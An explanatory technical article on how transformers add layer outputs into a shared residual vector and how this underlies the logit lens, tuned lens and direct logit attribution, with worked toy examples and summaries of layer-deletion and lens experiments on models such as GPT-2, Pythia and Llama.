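# How the Logit Lens, the Tuned Lens and Direct Logit Attribution Depend on Layers Adding to a Shared Vector

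## How a transformer builds up a hidden vector and reads a prediction from it

The logit lens, the tuned lens and direct logit attribution are methods for examining what a language model has computed partway through producing an answer. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to break a trained neural network into parts whose function a person can understand. All three rely on how layers combine in a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. Each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing it, and a final matrix turns that vector into a prediction. Some recent models combine their layers differently, and how well each method works on them depends on which part of the original arithmetic it relies on.

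### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

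*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers to encode the source sentence and a second, the decoder, to generate the target sentence. Most later language models keep only a decoder. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this decoder-only form the predominant framework for current state-of-the-art models.

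Such a model first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each input token in an embedding matrix, which holds one for every token in the vocabulary. In the 2017 transformer, these vectors had 512 coordinates, and Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each to encode the token's position in the text. Current models typically encode position inside the attention computation instead, as Zhang and colleagues note, so the starting vector is just the token's embedding.

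The network holds one vector for each token position, starting with the token's embedding. The vector's value at a given depth is called the hidden state. The embedding is written h_0, and the hidden state after l layers is written h_l. The model predicts the next token from only the final hidden state at the last position, but the other positions can affect the prediction through attention.

### What a layer computes

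Each layer has two sublayers, attention and then an MLP.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that run in parallel (eight in the 2017 model). Each head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices to produce three short vectors, a query, a key and a value (64 coordinates each in the 2017 model). To compute its output at one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, and divides each result by the square root of the number of coordinates in a key. A mask excludes later positions because, during training, they contain the tokens the model has to predict. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix, which brings it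 back to the full width of the hidden state.

Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step of an attention sublayer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that you get the same output if you cut the matrix into blocks, multiply each head's result by its own block and add the products. The sublayer's output is therefore a sum with one term per head.

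The MLP (multilayer perceptron; many authors write "feed-forward network") works on each position separately. In the 2017 version it computes

MLP(x) = W_2 · max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 coordinates to 2,048, the maximum sets negative coordinates to zero, and the second matrix maps the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers is the activation of one neuron. Multiplying by W_2 scales one fixed vector per neuron by that neuron's activation and adds the results, so the MLP's output is also a sum of vectors, plus the constant b_2. Many current models compute the activations with a gated formula instead, but they still finish with a matrix multiplication.

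Transformers also use normalisation to control the size of these vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The 2017 transformer normalised the hidden state after every addition. In the pre-norm arrangement, each sublayer normalises only the copy it takes as input, so normalisation doesn't change the hidden state. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes pre-norm as by far the more common choice among leading models.

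### The running sum

In a pre-norm transformer, then, one layer changes the hidden state in two steps:

c = h_l + Attention(h_l)

h_(l+1) = c + MLP(c)

Both functions include the normalisation of their input, and attention also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. Apart from normalisation, which they postpone, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, define a transformer layer by the same two additions. For most purposes one can lump them together and let F_l stand for everything the layer adds:

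h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

The subscript on F names the state that goes in, so layer 1 computes F_0(h_0), layer 2 computes F_1(h_1), and so on. Substituting each line into the next gives h_1 = h_0 + F_0(h_0), then h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1), and after all L layers

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

The final hidden state is the embedding plus one vector from every layer, called that layer's write. Each layer's write is itself the sum of the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP, so a single head's output is also called a write.

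To get a prediction, the model normalises h_L once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary token:

logits = W_U · Norm(h_L)

The result is one score, or logit, per token, equal to the dot product of the normalised hidden state with that token's row. A large logit means that the final state points strongly in the token's direction. Softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

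p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the two logits are. So it is usually more informative to ask what raised one token's logit relative to another's than what raised it in absolute terms.

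In a transformer with no layers, the final state is just the embedding, so the logits depend only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues observe that the best such a model can do is learn how often one token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The logits of every deeper transformer also include this direct term from embedding to unembedding, but it no longer has to match those frequencies, because the other terms supply part of them. One should not expect the unembedding to invert the embedding, since the embedding represents the current token and the unembedding scores candidates for the next one.

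### Linear in the writes, nonlinear in the input

Once a model has run on some text, the terms of the sum are fixed lists of numbers, and h_L is linear in them. Doubling one write, with the others held fixed, adds exactly one more copy of it to h_L. The network as a whole is not linear. Each F_l takes in a hidden state that already contains every earlier write, so the term F_1(h_1) is F_1(h_0 + F_0(h_0)), and the nesting gets deeper with every layer.

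Doubling the embedding h_0 shows that the final state is not a linear function of it, even though the final state is a sum. The first term of the sum doubles, but the attention sublayer of layer 1 writes practically the same vector as before, because normalisation removes the overall scale of its input. The input to the MLP of layer 1 changes from h_0 + Attention(h_0) to 2h_0 + Attention(h_0), which generally points in a different direction. Normalisation does not undo a change of direction, so the MLP writes a different vector, and so do all the layers after it. The final state is therefore not twice the old one, or any other simple function of it. The softmax inside attention and the cut-off at zero in the MLP also break linearity.

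One can still get a linear system for a single input by fixing the values of the nonlinear parts. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, where the first records every head's attention weights and the second reuses them. In a network with attention but no MLPs or normalisation, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. For an ordinary transformer, one must also freeze the divisors in the normalisation steps and the on-or-off state of each neuron. The frozen system reproduces the model's output exactly on the original input, but generally not on other text, for which the real network would compute different values.

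### Where the design and its interpretation come from

Additive layers predate the transformer and were introduced to help train deep networks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that making an image classifier deeper could make it worse even on its own training data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a 34-layer network without additive layers misclassified 28.54% of validation images, against 27.94% for an 18-layer version. A deeper network should be able to match a shallower one, because its extra layers could pass their input through unchanged, but training evidently failed to find such solutions. He and colleagues therefore added each block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x), so that the block computes F(x) + x and has to learn only the change F. This reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%,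 below the 27.88% of an 18-layer network with the same change. They called this design a residual network, or ResNet.

The 2015 blocks did not yet give a clean sum, because they applied a nonlinear function (the same cut-off at zero) to the total after each addition. The sequel by He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote out the unrolled sum for image networks and stated that it holds only if the skip path carries its input forward unchanged and nothing acts on the total after the addition. The paper contrasts this with a plain network, where, if one ignores the nonlinearities, the final vector is a long product of matrices applied to the input, and no layer's contribution is a separate term. Moving the nonlinear functions onto the branch that computes F met both requirements and let them train a network of 1,001 layers. A pre-norm transformer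 also meets both, since its normalisation sits on the branch.

Elhage and colleagues used this design to describe what a model does. They named the hidden state the residual stream and defined it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. They treat the stream as a channel that does no processing itself. Every layer "reads" from it by applying a linear map and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Multiplying an earlier layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives what they call virtual weights, which measure how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them.

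The stream also has many more dimensions than any one head uses. It has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a head often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other. But many neurons still have to share the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred neurons for every dimension. Information written to a subspace stays there until a later layer writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and heads delete information this way.

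Rewriting the model's computation as reads, writes and sums is algebra, and it holds for any model with the same update rule. How trained models use the stream is an empirical question, and the 2021 evidence came mainly from small transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues also leave normalisation out of most of their equations, on the grounds that one can fold it into neighbouring weights up to a scaling that varies with the input. Zhang and colleagues omit it for simplicity. The omission matters little at the start of each layer, where normalisation changes what the layer reads but not the stream itself. It matters more at the end, because the final normalisation divides by a number that depends on all the writes together.

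### The three tools and a two-layer example

The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and decodes it with the model's final normalisation and unembedding, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, first passes that hidden state through an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) learned separately for each layer. Direct logit attribution takes the final sum and splits a token's final logit into the contributions of each vector added to it.

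A very small model is enough to compare the three by hand. Suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, that hidden states have two coordinates, and that there is no normalisation anywhere. The unembedding vector of A is (1, 0) and that of B is (0, 1), so the first coordinate of the final state is A's logit and the second is B's. On one particular input the model computes the following:

| Step | Vector added | Hidden state afterwards |
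|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | h_0 = (1, 0) |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | h_1 = (1, 2) |
| Layer 2 | (1, −0.5) | h_2 = (2, 1.5) |

The final logits are 2 for A and 1.5 for B. Softmax turns this difference of 0.5 into probabilities of about 62% for A and 38% for B. The vector in the last row is what layer 2 writes when it receives (1, 2). The table doesn't show what layer 2 would have written if layer 1 had written something else.

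## What adding into a shared vector guarantees, and what it does not

In the two-layer example, the embedding and the two writes add up to the final state whatever the layers happen to compute. Calling a transformer "additive" usually implies more than that. Four different properties go under the name:

- *Exact sum*: the last hidden state equals the embedding plus every layer's write.
- *Linear readout*: apart from the final normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the last hidden state.
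- *Shared basis*: a direction in the hidden state means the same thing at every depth. If (1, 0) stands for "the next token is A" at the end, it also stands for that after layer 1.
- *Small or predictable later writes*: what the remaining layers add is either minor or follows from the current hidden state by a simple rule.

Adding each write to a running vector guarantees only that the vector is exactly the sum of the writes. The readout is linear because the network ends with a matrix, which is a separate design choice. Whether a model has a shared basis and small later writes depends on its trained weights, so one has to measure both properties.

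Direct logit attribution requires the exact sum and the linear readout. Given both, and with the divisor of the final normalisation held fixed, its contributions add up to the final logit for any weights. The logit lens requires neither, because it can decode any vector of the right size. But it leaves out all later writes, so its output resembles the model's prediction only if those writes have little effect and the current state already uses the final basis. The tuned lens works under weaker conditions, since its learned map can undo a fixed change of basis and add the average of the later writes.

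| Tool | Exact sum | Linear readout | Shared basis | Later writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | not needed | not needed | needed | must be small |
| Tuned lens | not needed | not needed | not needed | must be close to an affine function of the current state |
| Direct logit attribution | needed | needed | needed only to interpret the parts | can be any size |

### The additive form rules nothing out

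Any function G that turns one hidden state into another can be written as a residual layer, because G(x) = x + (G(x) − x), with G(x) − x as the write. This is true even if G discards its input and computes something unrelated.

Real layers are a little more limited. A pre-norm sublayer normalises its input, so it adds the same vector for x and for 2x and can't cancel both exactly. It can still come close if the states at that depth have similar lengths.

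The blog post that introduced the logit lens, *interpreting GPT* (2020) by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, used a rotation to show why the additive form isn't enough. It describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as OpenAI's language model GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotation preserves all the information, but the intermediate vectors no longer make sense when multiplied by the unembedding.

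Suppose layer 1 in the two-layer example also turns the hidden state clockwise by a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (y, −x). The state after layer 1 is then (2, −1) instead of (1, 2). Layer 2 turns it back before its usual computation, so the final state is still (2, 1.5). In the table, the margin is a vector's contribution to A's logit minus its contribution to B's.

| Step | Original: vector added | State afterwards | Margin | Rotated: vector added | State afterwards | Margin |
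|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | −2 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | +2 |
| Layer 2 | (1, −0.5) | (2, 1.5) | +1.5 | (0, 2.5) | (2, 1.5) | −2.5 |
| Total | | | +0.5 | | | +0.5 |

Both networks add vectors to a running state, and both give A a lead of 0.5. But according to direct logit attribution, layer 1 reduces A's lead in the original network and increases it in the rotated one, while layer 2 does the opposite. After layer 1, the logit lens gives A a probability of about 27% in the original network and 95% in the rotated one. The tuned lens can give the same answer for both, because its translator can reverse the quarter turn.

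The attribution for the rotated network is arithmetically correct, because layer 1 adds (1, −1) and subtracting that vector from the final sum would lower A's margin by 2. But most of what layer 2 adds undoes the rotation, so the individual numbers are weak evidence of which layer favoured which token.

### Carry maps and frozen coefficients

A more general update rule covers the rotated network as well as the designs that replace plain addition:

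h_(l+1) = M_l h_l + u_l

Here u_l is the layer's write and M_l is its carry map, the matrix by which it passes on what earlier layers wrote. Substituting each line into the next, as for the plain sum, gives

h_L = M_(L−1) ⋯ M_0 h_0 + Σ_l M_(L−1) ⋯ M_(l+1) u_l

Each layer's write reaches the final vector multiplied by the carry maps of all later layers, so the last write arrives unchanged. In plain addition, every carry map M is the identity. Otherwise, one has to multiply a write by the later carry maps before comparing it with the unembedding.

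The simplest alternative multiplies the state by a number λ at each step. Kaiming He and colleagues worked out this case in 2016 and pointed out that the product of many such factors can vanish or explode. With λ = 0.5 in each of 54 blocks, the original input would reach the end with a weight of about 6 × 10^−17. Gates and mixing matrices, which appear in later sections, are also carry maps.

Carry maps also allow a second attribution for the rotated network. If we treat the quarter turn as layer 1's carry map and the reverse turn as layer 2's, the writes are (2, 0) and (1, −0.5). The reverse turn carries (2, 0) to (0, 2) and returns the embedding to (1, 0), so the margins are +1, −2 and +1.5, as in the original network. The same function of the input therefore has two exact attributions, depending on what counts as carrying and what counts as writing. A standard transformer's design fixes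 the carry map M as the identity, and a rotation that training has built into the writes can't be seen from the architecture.

A carry map can also depend on the input. Suppose layer 2 of the original example multiplied the incoming state by a gate of 1/(1 + y), where y is the state's second coordinate. On this input y is 2, so the gate is 1/3, and the embedding arrives as (1/3, 0) and layer 1's write as (0, 2/3). If we freeze the gate at 1/3, as we can freeze attention weights and normalisation divisors, the parts add up exactly to the state the network computed. But if layer 1 had written nothing, the gate would have been 1 and the embedding would have arrived in full, so we can't rely on frozen coefficients to predict what the network would do without one of its writes.

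### Why a trained model might keep one basis

nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why trained transformers don't rotate their hidden states at every layer. The first is that every layer computes x + f(x), so a layer can easily leave a vector unchanged, and the basis tends to stay the same unless there is some reason to change it. The second is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This is almost the same as penalising the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. If one layer makes a change of size 10, the penalty is proportional to 100, but if ten layers each make a change of size 1, the total penalty is proportional to only 10.

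An experiment by He and colleagues bears on the first reason. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, along with versions that replaced the identity in every block with other carry maps. With the identity, the network misclassified 6.61% of test images. A learned matrix raised this to 12.22%, although training could have set the matrix to the identity. A learned gate gave 12.86% when it started half open, but 6.91% when it started almost fully open, which made it close to the identity. The worse versions also had higher error on the training images, so the problem lay in optimisation rather than in what the networks could represent.

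Training evidently has trouble finding the identity when it isn't built in, so building it in makes a difference. This gives some support to the first reason, although the experiment doesn't test whether a network with a built-in identity keeps one basis. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) comes closer to addressing that question. To replace a feature, a residual block has to write the feature's negative, which should be at least as hard to learn as the identity. If residual blocks are easier to train, they probably stay close to their input most of the time.

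In GPT-2, the state after the first layer already decoded to something closer to the final output than to the input token, a counterexample to the gradual change from input to output that nostalgebraist had expected. A follow-up measurement relative to the input showed a much smaller jump, so the early jump is partly due to the choice of measure. The model may also change the vector early because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. An unchanged embedding would therefore raise the logit of the current token, which is rarely the right next one.

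The evidence for the second reason is weaker. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that at the start of training all sublayers write vectors of about the same length, because normalisation equalises their inputs. The running sum keeps growing, so later writes are smaller relative to it. A model could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay discourages this. Csordás et al. infer this effect of weight decay from common training practice. A direct test would train matched models with and without weight decay.

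Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, the length of a layer's write relative to the hidden state is fairly steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. If weight decay spread the work evenly, one would instead expect writes of similar importance throughout. Even a perfect spread wouldn't guarantee a shared basis, because a rotation can also be divided among layers. A quarter turn over 40 layers needs only 2.25 degrees per layer, which a layer can produce with a write about 4% as long as the hidden state. Small writes can therefore add up to a completely different basis. The section on the tuned lens covers measurements of such drift.

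### Iterative inference in image networks

The first evidence that trained residual networks share a basis came from deleting layers. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared a 110-layer residual network with a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer replaces the previous vector. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance, while deleting one of the residual network's 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss at the blocks that change the image resolution. With ten blocks deleted, the error was still only around 20%. The error also rose gradually as more random pairs of blocks were swapped.

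Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2^54 paths from input to output, and removing one block still leaves half of them. They conclude that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. But because blocks are nonlinear, the output isn't a sum of 2^54 separate results, and removing one path can change the others. The path count alone also doesn't explain the robustness. A network that rotated its state at every block would have just as many paths, but after a block was deleted, all later blocks would receive vectors in the wrong basis.

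Greff and colleagues proposed that successive blocks keep improving an estimate of the same features, which they call unrolled iterative estimation. If so, the difference between a feature's intermediate value and the value it settles on should average zero. They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network whose blocks are divided into four stages, with the vector size changing between stages. The average difference was close to zero in the first three stages, but the last stage underestimated the values the features settled on. An average near zero is weak evidence by itself, since rotating features that average zero would also produce it. The spread of the differences also shrank from block to block within each stage, which is stronger evidence.

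Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let 𝓛 be the loss, a measure of the network's error, as a function of the hidden state. For small writes,

𝓛(h_L) ≈ 𝓛(h_l) + Σ_(j≥l) F_j(h_j) · ∂𝓛(h_j)/∂h_j

The gradient ∂𝓛/∂h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it should favour writes that point against the gradient. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' image networks, the writes did so on average in every block, most clearly in the later ones. But in two of the four designs, the first blocks wrote vectors up to twice as long as their input. The approximation doesn't hold for writes that large, and removing those blocks ruined the accuracy. The researchers conclude that early blocks build new representations and later blocks refine them.

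Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open 32-layer language model. In every layer, the write pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine between the two, which would be −1 for exactly opposite directions, never exceeded 0.05 in size. This alignment is still far stronger than chance, because the space has over eight million dimensions and 95% of random pairs had cosines above −0.0006. But even a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of the write's squared length lies along the gradient. Layers reliably reduce the loss, but this analysis doesn't capture what the rest of each write does.

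### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues also deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy without retraining. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Elsewhere, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one.

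Swaps are better evidence for a shared basis than deletions. A deletion may do little harm only because the layer did little, but after a swap both layers still run, each on a state it never received in training. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes swapping from replacement, in which one layer's weights overwrite another's. It measures damage by the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero when they are identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping did less damage than replacement for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers. In Qwen3-8B, no replacement had a divergence below 0.10, Garcia's threshold for calling two layers similar. Neighbouring layers can evidently work in the same basis and still compute different things.

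Garcia goes further and argues that if two layers can trade places, neither depends much on what the other writes, but this doesn't follow. If one layer writes 0.1 times its input and the other writes 0.2 times its input, swapping them doesn't change the output, yet in either order the second layer's write depends on the first's. An unchanged output shows only that the first layer's write changes the second's by the same amount in either order, and that amount could be zero or large.

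Removing a single middle layer usually does little harm in newer models too. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that for 21 of the 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B, removing that layer alone raises perplexity by less than 0.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that removing layer 17 raised perplexity by 2.5%, but removing layer 6 raised it by 73.9%.

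The damage also grows faster than the number of deletions. In Garcia's tests, removing three layers from GPT-2 Medium degraded performance by 22.3%, while the effects of removing each layer alone add up to 17.0%. Deleting adjacent layers can do much more damage than deleting separated ones. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of skipping eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by repeatedly refining a draft. The model kept 94% of its original accuracy on school mathematics problems when the skipped layers were well separated, but only 40% when they were consecutive.

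Other results suggest that the basis is shared within stretches of layers rather than across the whole network. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped or repeated blocks of layers in a pretrained language model and found a boundary at layer 6. Accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both sides of it. Skipping layers from layer 25 on had little effect, and repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly improved the results. A direct comparison of the hidden states showed the same two boundaries.

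How much later layers depend on earlier ones also changes with depth. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time, on ten mathematics problems, and recorded the largest relative change in each later layer's write. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later writes a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though the second-half layers mattered about as much for the prediction. Late layers therefore seem to make largely independent contributions, so frozen writes should better approximate the network's behavior there. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences, where skipping early layers usually had large downstream effects and skipping late ones often had only minor ones.

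When a write points partly against the current hidden state, the model could be deleting information or changing its basis. Csordás and colleagues found that writes tend to point this way in much of the first half of the network, which they interpret as erasing features. But rotating a vector by an angle θ also requires a write that points partly against it, with a cosine of −sin(θ/2) between the write and the vector.

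None of these experiments tests exactly the assumption behind the logit lens. Decoding a middle layer is equivalent to deleting every layer after it, and deleting layers at the end of the network can do far more harm than deleting them in the middle. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* reports that removing layers from the end raised perplexity to 62 on a Mistral model and 2,467 on a Qwen model.

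Two models with the same additive design can differ in how much the logit lens recovers from their middle layers, depending on how they were trained. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) added a training penalty on large changes to the hidden state in the final layers. In Llama-style models with 170 million to 3.4 billion parameters, stopping at any middle layer then gave better predictions than stopping at the same layer of a model trained without the penalty.

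## The logit lens: decoding an unfinished sum

In a pre-norm transformer, the final state is the hidden state after layer l plus every later write. The model's logits are therefore

logits = W_U · Norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)))

Belrose and colleagues derive the logit lens by setting all the writes in this sum to zero, which leaves

lens_l = W_U · Norm(h_l)

The lens needs no training, and one run of the model gives a reading for every layer at every token position. After the last layer, the lens leaves out no writes, so it gives the model's actual output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why telling a model not to do something can backfire, checks on every prompt that the two match.

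In the two-layer example, the lens gives B after layer 1, although the model's final output is A. The reading accurately describes the unfinished sum, in which B leads by 1. It predicts the output poorly because layer 2 then shifts the margin by 1.5 in A's favour, leaving A ahead by 0.5.

The lens in effect decodes the output of a shortened model that nobody trained to work on its own. Ordinary training only scores the full model's output, so layer 1 may well write (0, 2) because layer 2 uses it as an input, rather than because B is a good answer.

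The example leaves out normalisation. The lens divides h_l by its own size, while the model divides the finished sum by the size of h_L. If the finished sum is ten times as long as h_l, the lens shows margins between tokens about ten times as large as those h_l contributes to the final logits. With a normalisation that only rescales, the difference in scale can't change which token ranks first, but it does change the probabilities. A lens probability of 90% at layer 10 therefore doesn't mean that the first ten layers supplied 90% of the final prediction.

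### What the lens showed in GPT-2

*interpreting GPT* applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states with 1,600 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense and sometimes simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. They improved with depth and often settled on the model's final answer well before the last layer.

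Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the lens gave words like "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", it gave "oreceptor" before changing to "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, but the text continued with "billion". The guesses thus converged on the model's own output, which doesn't always match the actual text.

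Looking only at the top token understates how early the model narrows down its prediction. nostalgebraist also recorded how the model's final prediction ranked at each layer, and by the middle layers it was usually near the top even when another token ranked first.

The input token dropped out of the top readings after the first layer, but in later layers it often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The rank also depended on context, since it changed very differently across layers for three commas in the same passage.

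Another test used a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats it up to the word "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. nostalgebraist found this surprising, because the repetition is plain from the input. But at the position of the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually high rank throughout the network. Attention in any layer can copy information from an earlier position, so the word may have stayed there until a late layer copied it. A reading at one position is therefore weak evidence of what is available at the others.

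### Where it failed, and which property broke

The lens works much less well on some models released after GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues reported in 2023 that it often failed to produce plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, for the multilingual model BLOOM, and for the smallest version of Meta's OPT, which has 125 million parameters. All of these models use plain addition, so the failures must come from the two properties the lens depends on, a basis shared across layers and small writes by later layers.

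For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist had already tried a remedy in 2021, which keeps the last layer and drops only the layers between it and h_l:

extended lens_l = W_U · Norm(h_l + F_(L−1)(h_l))

Suppose a network computes in a rotated basis and only its last layer rotates the state back. The ordinary lens would fail at every depth before the last layer, but the extended lens would correct for the rotation each time because it keeps that layer. If the last ten layers together rotated the state back, keeping only one of them would undo just a fraction of the rotation. The retained layer also receives a state from much earlier in the network than any it received in training, so what it adds may not suit that state.

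The remedy only partly worked. On a sample text, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The partial success suggests that the last layer does some of the conversion into the final basis, while earlier layers do the rest or make other large additions to the shared vector.

The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top decoded token was often the input token. Like GPT-2, both models use one matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a hidden state that is still mostly the original embedding will decode to the token that produced it. If this is the cause, the basis was shared and the lens decoded the sum correctly, but the assumption about later writes was wrong, because later layers still had to replace the input token with a prediction.

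Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias. They averaged its probability for each vocabulary token over a large amount of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens could be wrong on every prediction and still score zero if its average probability for each token matched the model's. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits, which means the lens gave the tokens the model predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability, in a geometric average. The final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

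A likely source of such a bias is that the later layers' writes don't average to zero. If the remaining layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the model can rely on that vector as a constant, but the lens always omits it. In the two-layer example, suppose layer 2 wrote (1, −0.5) on every input. The lens after layer 1 would then always understate A's margin by 1.5. This error is large but predictable, and adding the missing vector would remove it.

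The bias also means that changes in the readings from layer to layer can't be interpreted entirely as the model revising its beliefs in light of new evidence. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. But anyone who knows which tokens the lens underrates can predict that their probabilities will rise, on average, in later layers. Part of the change is the lens's own error shrinking as fewer writes are missing.

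### Tied and untied embeddings

The original logit lens post treated GPT-2's single matrix as a dictionary between vocabulary and hidden states that should work at any depth. Using the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce output logits is called weight tying, and it saves parameters. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has two separate matrices, which make up over 73% of its parameters, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). At 2.8 billion parameters the share is about 9%, so larger models have less reason to tie.

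Current models follow this pattern. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models with tied matrices. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters also tie them, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep them separate too.

The lens formula contains only the unembedding, so the lens runs the same way on tied and untied models. Before the first layer, it tends to return the input token in a tied model but need not in an untied one. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's embedding and unembedding vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found an average cosine of 0.012, so a token's embedding in that model hardly points towards its unembedding vector.

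Results from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B don't show that tying the input and output matrices helps the lens, even though tying forces input and output into one space. Both models tie their matrices, but the lens works on GPT-2 and fails on most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

Lopardo and colleagues found that tying can make early layers harder to decode. They trained tuned lenses on tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and measured how far each lens's predictions diverged from the model's final output. At the input, the divergence was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap narrowed with depth. The two versions were also trained on different editions of the dataset, so tying may not be the only cause. In two other model families, the tied model also had higher divergence in its early layers.

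Their explanation is that the shared matrix mostly learns to be an unembedding. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, the tied OLMo matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.525 with its embedding. Early in training, the matrix receives a much stronger error signal from the output side than from the input side. When the researchers scaled up the input side's signal, the bias towards the output shrank. The first layers of a tied model therefore start from vectors suited to scoring predictions and have to turn them into useful input.

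### How researchers use it on recent models

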